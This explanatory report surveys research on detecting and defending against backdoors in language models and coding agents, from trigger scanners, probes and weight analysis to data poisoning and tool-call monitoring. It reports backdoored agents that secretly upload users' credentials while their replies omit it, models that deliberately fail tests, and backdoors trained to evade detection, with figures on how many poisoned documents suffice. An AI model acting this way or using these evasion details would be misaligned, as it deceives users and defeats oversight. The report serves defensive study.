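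Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to which phrases will work. The Qwen model learned to respond to "RFC", so almost any RFC citation set off the backdoor, but citations of other standards in the same form worked only 17% of the time. A Llama model trained on the same data instead learned the first word of the trigger, "per". In two of its three poisoned versions, phrases starting with those letters, including a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory", worked 84% to 90% of the time. For the second trigger, the Qwen model seemed to rely on several words together. Lelle can't yet explain what determines which part of a trigger a model learns, so a defender can't predict which phrases to include in a scan.

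The same thresholds correctly classified all the adapters that Lelle tested for a larger Qwen model and for the Llama model, but each of those groups had only one clean adapter. Four clean adapters are a weak basis for a threshold, because a fifth from the same population has a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all four. The clean adapter in the second-trigger experiment exceeded the original gap threshold, which would have been a false alarm.

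This task also makes the payload obvious, because the model gives only two answers and an attacker wants one. With a coding assistant, the defender would have to decide what counts as a suspicious answer to each phrase.

The table sets out what each method requires and where it fails.

| Method | What the defender must have or know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights, and a test suited to the kind of payload | The trigger doesn't leak, leaks too rarely, or ranks below pieces of the payload |
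| BAIT | The model's token probabilities, and a payload with nearly fixed wording | The payload varies in wording, or harmless text is just as predictable |
| ICLScan | The payload | The payload is unknown; it missed many backdoors even when the payload was known |
| CodeScan, by Yan and colleagues | The class of vulnerability, suitable clean prompts, and a reliable model to judge code | The flaw is not on the defender's list, or probably if it takes a new form in each program |
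| Test phrases, as used by Lelle | Phrases that share the right tokens with the trigger, a way to recognise the payload, and clean adapters for comparison | No phrase is close enough to the trigger, especially if the backdoor is weak or depends on several words |

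## Looking for the behaviour in activations and weights

A scanner that checks a model's answers finds nothing if none of its prompts sets off the payload. The activations and weights may still contain evidence, because something inside the model has to respond to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner already uses one internal signal, the unusual attention pattern around a trigger, to rank its candidates. Other methods rely entirely on internal evidence. A defender can use different methods depending on whether they have only the suspect model, also have a clean original, or know something about the trigger or payload.

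### With only the suspect model

To build a probe, a defender needs two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used as few as two prompts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The defender runs both through the model and records the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Write h(x) for the activations on prompt x. The probe's direction d is the difference between two averages, and the score of a new prompt is its dot product with d:

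d = average h(dangerous answers) − average h(harmless answers)

score(x) = d · h(x)

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, (5, 2) for "no" and (1, 3) for "yes". Then d is (4, −1). A prompt with activations (6, 2) scores 22 and one with (2, 2) scores 6, so an alarm threshold of 14 would separate them.

Anthropic tested such probes on models it had trained to write vulnerable code, or to insult the user, when a cue was present. The prompts used to build the probes contained neither the cue nor any example of the payload. Anthropic scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a prompt that triggers the payload scores higher than one that doesn't. The probe built from the two prompts reached 99.3%, and probes built from several similar questions also exceeded 99%.

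With this AUROC, if the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a probe set to flag 1% of clean prompts would catch about 87% of triggered ones. Most of its alarms would still be false if triggers were rare, as with the scanners.

The controls make the result harder to interpret. The method found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. But in the backdoored model, probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, yet the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. This is probably because triggered and clean coding prompts had very different activations. In the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly in whether the cue was present. Anthropic warned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors.

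Even a perfect probe flags nothing until the trigger appears in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one on clean inputs.

A direction that detects a backdoor might also be expected to switch it off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions and steered the models by adding a multiple of it to the activations:

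h′ = h + αd

This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering vector switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Steering could also damage written answers in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks didn't detect.

The two results are compatible because Anthropic only used the direction to classify prompts. Suppose one number in the activations records that the trigger is present and another causes the payload. Both are 0 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones. A probe that reads the first number detects the trigger every time, but setting that number to 0 does not stop the payload.

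A steering vector's effect can also depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. So even if a direction is easy to interpret with a probe, its effect on behaviour needs a separate test.

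A defender can also search for hidden behaviour without choosing any questions. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a search for a vector of fixed size that, when added to an early layer's activations, changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. The search exposed backdoors in 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on a simple arithmetic task. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried similar searches on a model that refused requests about fruit. Some of the vectors made the model refuse, but they didn't work consistently across prompts, and the researchers couldn't infer from them that fruit was the trigger.

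Backdoors written directly into a few neurons, the individual units of a layer, may be easier to find. Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of models edited this way, with a false alarm rate of 9.7%, without using a reference model. Fine-tuning changes weights much more broadly, so the result gives little indication of how well the detector would find a backdoor planted through poisoned data.

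### Comparing activations with the original model

A defender who has the original model can look at what the fine-tuning changed, but most of the changes may be benign. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. These models differ from their originals by design, so a difference alone wouldn't reveal an added backdoor.

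The difference in activations between a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal the subject of the training. In 2025 work on narrow fine-tuning, researchers measured this difference over the first few tokens of random text. When they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. This can suggest a subject to investigate, but it doesn't identify a trigger.

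Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed comparison. They rebuild a set of activations as a sum of learned directions, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant, and training keeps most of the amounts f₁ to f_m at zero for any one input. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) backdoored a 360-million-parameter model to write code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave a particular year. Kumar trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the backdoored and original models' activations, and compared them with crosscoders, which learn features from both models' activations together. Kumar scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false positive rate. At the main layer tested, the best difference-based feature had 100% precision,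 25% recall and a score of 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

The low recall comes from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 25% (125/500), and the score could not exceed 0.40. The difference-based features reached that maximum, but the score does not measure how many triggers they would catch with a lower threshold.

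A real defender would have a harder time, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. Without labels, a defender would have to search through 3,840 features in the smaller autoencoder or 30,720 in the larger one. The backdoor was also heavily trained, with poisoned examples making up 40% of the fine-tuning data.

### Prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for labels by fine-tuning a clean public model to imitate the suspect's activations. The defender uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts the clean model r to match the suspect s by lowering

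average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l^r(x) − h_l^s(x)‖²

where l runs over the layers. If none of the prompts is close to the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then gives both models new prompts and ranks them by how much the activations differ.

Prompts close to the trigger also produce large differences, even if they don't set off the payload. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts on models including the one that quoted Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans. On that model, prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could guess much of the trigger. The model doesn't have to write an answer, because the method reads activations at the end of the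 prompt.

The table shows how well the method ranked the groups by their relevance to each hidden behaviour, with 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1/log₂(1 + its rank), so third place gives 0.5.

| Hidden behaviour | Expected score for a random ranking | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Slanted policy advice for users who claim a federal job | 0.31 | 0.62 |
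| A hostile phrase after a fixed string | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Harmful compliance after an arbitrary string, two models | 0.31 | 0.80 and 0.85 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The method didn't find the arbitrary strings, even though they scored high. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, an informal account of the method, explains that ordinary prompts don't resemble these triggers. The groups that stood out were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other weapons, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the clean model in this test had gone through separate safety training, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two such models would differ somewhat in how they refuse even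 without tampering.

The test pool made the task somewhat easier than a real audit. The researchers had added a few groups that were close to the triggers, and the same language model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance. The researchers also describe a score in the top 5% as a strong signal, but about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%.

The method did hold up against one attempt at evasion, which involved only one backdoor. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, it worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. In the best-hidden version, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

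### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers words from the trigger without running the suspect model at all. If fine-tuning has taught a model to respond to a word, it has probably changed how the early layers process that word more than how they process others. Write ΔW for the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let x_k be the input that token k normally gives that matrix, measured in the original model. The strength of the change for token k is

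σ(k) = average over the matrices of ‖ΔW x_k‖

Ranking tokens by σ doesn't work, because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even when there is no backdoor. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses several clean fine-tunes of the same original to measure how unusual each token's change is:

z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

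Suppose a common word has a σ of 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is then 0.5. A rare word with a σ of 3.0, against a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has a z of 10. The rare word is much more suspicious even though its σ is only a third as large.

In Khilar's worked example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question about a capital city made the model agree with any answer the user suggested, even a wrong one. The method scored all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary at several places in the early layers and kept the highest score for each token. After discarding punctuation and short fragments, it ranked "ledger" first. An auditor could then test likely phrases containing that word.

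The method's first choice was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. These models were versions of two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and used only six trigger phrases in total. In a comparison on three other triggers, the method recovered all three with standardisation against clean models and none without it.

Khilar also designed attacks that defeat the method. In one set of 16 models, the backdoor was outside the layers that the method reads, and the attacker had disguised the gap. The method recovered none of the triggers. In another eight models, the attacker knew the method's formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method failed on all eight, although the backdoors still worked every time and clean accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model.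 A longer list of candidates might have included it, but would also have given the auditor more false leads.

Finding a trigger word doesn't show which weights make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method also returned the trigger for a model whose backdoor no longer worked.

Clean models can look suspicious if their training differs from that of the comparison models. The related test for whether a backdoor exists flagged two of six clean models before it was corrected for the size of the weight changes. The models in the main results had at most half a billion weights. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with 7 billion, so success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

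Other methods use weight changes to guide an investigation. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and monitors behaviour associated with them. According to Khilar, the method flagged 56–100% of backdoored prompts with at most 1% false positives, but can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

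### When the payload or trigger is known

A defender may suspect a particular payload without knowing what sets it off. Qin and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit. They gave the model ordinary prompts and looked for a push to its activations that would produce the payload y*. In their most successful method, the push was a combination of sparse-autoencoder features, chosen to minimise

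average of −ln p(y* | x, push Dv) + λ Σ_j |v_j|

where the columns of D are the feature directions and v gives the amount of each. The second term favours pushes that use few features, so that a person can read their descriptions and guess the trigger.

This recovered the triggers of all three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused requests about fruit, and another gave a fixed reply only when a prompt concerned both fruit and snow sports. Hua built the third, and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the reply. The search turned up features related to astrology and divine guidance, and through further tests Qin found that the trigger was a combination of astrology and prophetic language.

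Qin and colleagues call these results weak evidence. Each payload was a fixed sentence that hinted at its trigger, such as a refusal that mentioned not liking fruit. A simpler method they tried, which also uses sparse-autoencoder features, still found the fruit trigger when given only the first words, "I won't answer", so the hint doesn't fully explain the results. But a fixed sentence is also an unusually simple payload.

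The method failed in two more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found pushes that made it warn about bananas, but the features didn't point to peanuts. In an ordinary Llama model, they tried to recover the idea of Mars from the names of its two moons. Their simpler method found one Mars-related feature among many unrelated ones, at one of the three layers tested. The more complex method found none among its top ten features, although its pushes produced the names. So a push can produce the payload without revealing what normally causes it.

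Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour either. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with planted, harmless triggers that make them continue English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. They then removed those features on triggered prompts to see if the language switch stopped, and added them on clean prompts to see if it started.

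Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model often detected the trigger very accurately, but changing them rarely affected the output language. The useful features were mostly in the residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output. Even there, features that detected the trigger well didn't always control the language. In one middle layer of the larger model, the best French and German features both detected their triggers with an F1 score of 0.946. Adding a French feature caused the model to continue up to 95% of clean prompts in French, but adding a German feature caused it to continue at most 7% in German. These are the best results from several runs, so the detection and steering figures may come from different features. The researchers suspect that German was harder to control because it made up less than 1% of the training text.

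In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that the same features can sometimes be used both to detect backdoors and to mitigate them. They compared clean and backdoored Qwen3-8B models on triggered prompts and found five features that changed strongly for at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features, and a probe direction trained to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour, on four other backdoors.

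| Payload of the new backdoor | Reduction in attack success, best of the five features | Reduction in attack success, probe direction | Clean prompts that produced the payload, probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 4% | 46% |
| Harmful advice when a certain country is mentioned | 81% | 38% | 99% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted with LoRA | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42% | 1% | 100% |

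The probe direction could bring out the payloads but was poor at suppressing them, which fits the failure Harabor and colleagues reported. However, producing the wrong sentiment label is an easy test, because an intervention that makes the model always give the same label could score 100%.

The results for the features are more encouraging, but the table shows only the best of the five for each backdoor. A defender who didn't know the backdoor would have to choose a feature in advance. The feature with the best average across these four backdoors reduced attack success by 96% in one case but only 42% in another. Attack success can also fall because the push has damaged the model, so a defender would need to check the model's answers to ordinary prompts too.

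### How far the test results carry over

The tests closest to naturally learned behaviour had the weakest results. Activation-matched fine-tuning worked much better on deliberately planted backdoors than on political censorship in released models, and Qin and colleagues succeeded only with toy triggers. Neither comparison is conclusive, because censorship may be more diffuse than a backdoor and the moons of Mars are an ordinary fact. Still, both are reasons to expect lower success rates outside the laboratory.

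Most of the test models were also trained on a far higher share of poisoned data than an attacker could probably achieve by planting web pages. Poisoned examples made up 40% of Kumar's fine-tuning data and 12.5% of Khilar's. In the models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. The pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues used at most 0.1% poisoned data. A smaller share could leave a weaker internal trace, but a weak backdoor may still be detectable. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked the Harry Potter model during training, the warning signal appeared before the backdoor worked reliably.

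Szablewski and colleagues found that how researchers make a test model can matter as much as the detector. A fairer test would include backdoors made by several methods, including some designed to evade detection. The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* does this, with one backdoor built specifically for evasion. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A warning can therefore justify investigating the model further or not using it, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

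An attacker's control over training also affects how well these methods would work. The attackers who defeated Khilar's method trained the model themselves and could adjust it until the signal disappeared. Someone who can only add documents to a public dataset can't do this, so detection might work better against them. But a backdoor planted during pretraining is already in the original model, so comparing a later fine-tune with that original could miss it. The defender would need a clean model from another source, whose activations would differ for many reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

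## Screening training data and watching what agents do

A defender can screen the data before training a model, or check an agent's actions as it works. Neither requires finding the backdoor or knowing its trigger. How well screening protects a model depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

### How many documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training text. When the attack worked, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

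At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest of these was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount, which varied the dilution without changing the model's size.

They measured the payload by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the text as hard to predict:

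perplexity = e^(−average of ln p(token))

An attack counted as successful if the rise was more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same percentage of the training text at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. Because the number needed stays nearly constant, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more clean text. Each new source of text also gives the attacker another place to plant it.

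The pattern held for two other payloads. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model so that a trigger would switch it from English to German, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

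These behaviours are all fairly simple, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes payloads. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish straight after pretraining and did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In the German experiment, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor.

### What a filter leaves behind

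If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into the raw text and a filter catches a share c of them, 2,500(1 − c) remain on average.

| Share caught | Poisoned documents left out of 2,500 | Number planted that would leave 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 2.5 | 250,000 |

If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves 250, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. The filter would have to catch 96% to leave only 100, the number that failed. An attacker who can plant more documents can make up for a better filter.

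An average catch rate can also mislead. One attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none, depending on whether it detects the pattern they share.

False alarms do less harm in screening training data than in scanning models. If a filter wrongly discarded 1% of a corpus of 260 million documents, the developer would lose 2.6 million clean ones and still have plenty to train on. But nobody could read all the discarded documents to find the few hundred poisoned ones and trace who planted them.

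The remainders in the table are hard to interpret for any payload other than gibberish. The most successful attack by Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. With about 500,000 poisoned tokens, their lowest rate, the rare string still made their largest agent produce the command, but on only about 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the payload was a tool call that uploads the user's credentials, and the poison was in the fine-tuning data. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate.

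A model can produce gibberish without learning any particular text, but an agent has to reproduce a command exactly, and writing a flaw suited to each codebase would take even more skill. The studies also poisoned different stages of training, used documents of different lengths and set different thresholds for success. A run that missed the 90% threshold could still be dangerous. In four SilentCall runs that differed only in the random seed, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Leaving 25 poisoned documents in the training data may therefore be unsafe, and a more complicated payload may need more than 250.

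### Poison in real web crawls

Much of the text an attacker plants on the web never reaches a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates this loss for comments posted on other people's web pages. The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, rather than on live sites, and ran the copies through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

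Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the dataset is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Most of those attempts would fail simply because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,400. Some sites would block automated posting, which the estimate doesn't take into account.

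The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. This suggests the pages were rejected mostly because of the rest of their content, not the poisoned comments. An attacker can make up for these losses by poisoning more pages.

Graf and colleagues compare their estimate with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but Graf's poisoned comments were much shorter, averaging 37.5 words compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The best evidence that 250 documents are enough is for gibberish attacks, which rewriting would probably remove. The fact-stating documents that Hu and colleagues used are more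 like the false claims that survived.

Getting poisoned text into the dataset also doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points, which could be noise because the test had only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies.

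Some people already try to poison web crawls. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. People found defects in 66.5% of a sample of 164 of its code documents. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the public filters used for the StarCoder2 coding model, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. At that pass rate, 2,340 of 2,500 poisoned programs would remain after filtering.

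Poisoned examples from three published attacks passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters check a document's form but not whether its content is correct. The filters removed much more of Poison Fountain's prose, but mainly because it was formatted like technical documentation. One of their rules removed real documentation at an even higher rate.

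Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, the dataset on which Hu and colleagues trained their agents. They found one page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless series of pages of generated nonsense. This shows that such text can reach a released dataset, but the page contained no backdoor, and the researchers didn't train a model on any of the output. Their result for code also assumes that somebody uploads the code to public repositories, and AI companies may use better filters than the public ones.

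A filter that looks for harmful content should do better than one that checks formatting, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a project at Anthropic, that harmful training data can pass a safety screen. A content filter may also miss ordinary prose like that used by Hu and colleagues, or data like that of Clarke and colleagues, which does most of its harm when mixed with other data.

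Developers can also filter by source, which doesn't require them to recognise the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find recent additions. These measures would discard some useful discussion, and none would stop an attacker who owns the website.

### Tool calls the user never sees

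An agent writes tool calls, which other software carries out, and then a reply for the user. A person or benchmark that checks only the reply can't detect an extra call that the reply leaves out.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 8 billion weights to do what the user asked but also upload the user's credentials when the date given to the agent fell in a chosen year. The agents uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with a date in that year and at most 0.6% of others. In the main test, no reply mentioned the upload.

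The agents had learned to leave out the upload because the replies in their training conversations never mentioned it. When the researchers gave the original model the same call and its result, more than 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. So an honest-sounding summary from a fine-tuned agent is poor evidence of what the agent did.

The researchers tested four ways of detecting the backdoor. They compared the poisoned models with benign ones fine-tuned in the same way but only on the clean conversations. The table shows the results, with the first method split in two.

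| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small classifier that checks each tool call | The tool calls | Caught every upload; flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls |
| The same classifier, with a language model judging the calls it rates most dangerous | The tool calls and the conversation | Caught every upload; flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Sampling unusually random answers to ordinary prompts | The weights, and a way to recognise the payload | The upload appeared in 2–4% of answers from poisoned models and in none from benign ones |
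| Measuring how far the weights moved from the original model | The original model, and a benign model trained the same way | The largest shift was 2.2 times the benign model's at 4 billion weights and 1.5 times at 8 billion |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a benign model | No reliable difference |

The combined monitor is the most practical of these, because it needs no access to the weights and can stop a call before it runs. It took about half a second per call on average. It detected every malicious call in the test, but all of them were the same upload, to a destination whose name hinted at data theft. The test therefore shows only that the monitor recognises one rather obvious payload in many conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on a variety of payloads.

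A false alarm rate of 1.73% could still be a nuisance. If false alarms were independent, an agent that made 50 legitimate calls in a session would set off at least one about 58% of the time. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, a user may well ignore a real one.

The other successful methods have drawbacks too. In the sampling test, the researchers searched for an upload they already knew, which a real defender couldn't do. The weight comparison depends on the publisher describing the training honestly.

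### Which harms each control can stop

Microsoft researchers, including two who worked on the trigger scanner, treat poisoned coding agents as a supply-chain problem in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). They warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. A company that vets only the models it downloads would miss poison in a dataset it uses for its own fine-tuning.

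The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that a coding agent inherits the privileges of the developer who runs it. If the developer can read passwords and publish software, the agent can too.

A company can limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, and by restricting which files, commands and network addresses the agent can use. It can also require a person to approve an action before it runs, and keep provenance records of where a dataset or model came from and who changed it.

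| Control | Running an attacker's program | Uploading credentials | Writing subtly insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines the damage to the sandbox | Protects secrets kept outside it | No protection once the code leaves the sandbox |
| Limited permissions | Stops it if the agent can't run downloaded programs | Stops it if the agent can't read the secrets or reach the attacker's address | No protection, because the agent needs permission to write code |
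| Human approval | Stops it if the person reads and understands the command | Stops it if the person notices the extra call | Helps only if the person finds the flaw |
| Provenance records | Can exclude an untrusted model or dataset before use | Same | Same |

Sandboxes and limited permissions work the same way whether or not anyone suspects the model, but useful agents need some access. An agent that installs packages has to download and run other people's programs, so simply banning that would stop much of its ordinary work.

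People tend to review an agent's calls less carefully over time. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who check each call at first, then switch to automatic approval after a run of correct results. They didn't measure how often this happens, but a backdoored agent would encourage it by behaving well when its trigger is absent. In their tests, the malicious call came alongside the legitimate one 95% to 97% of the time, which would make the malicious call easier to overlook.

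Of the four controls, only provenance records could keep out all three payloads, because they don't depend on what the payload is. But a record of where something came from doesn't show that it is safe. A record can correctly name the website a poisoned comment came from, and a trusted publisher may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

Records also have to match what the software loads. Trent describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the firm AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. It affected four major coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Plugin marketplaces recorded which reviewed version of a plugin an agent should install, but the agents never checked that they had installed that version. An attacker could use this flaw to run code on the user's machine without the user clicking anything.

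Command filters and tool-call monitors can't be expected to catch subtle insecure code. An agent that writes code using ECB mode encryption issues the same kind of command as one that writes code using a secure mode, since both save a file. The flaw causes harm later, when someone runs the program, perhaps on a customer's server that the agent never touched. Catching the flaw requires examining the code itself with security tests and reviews, which missed many flaws in the studies of coding assistants.
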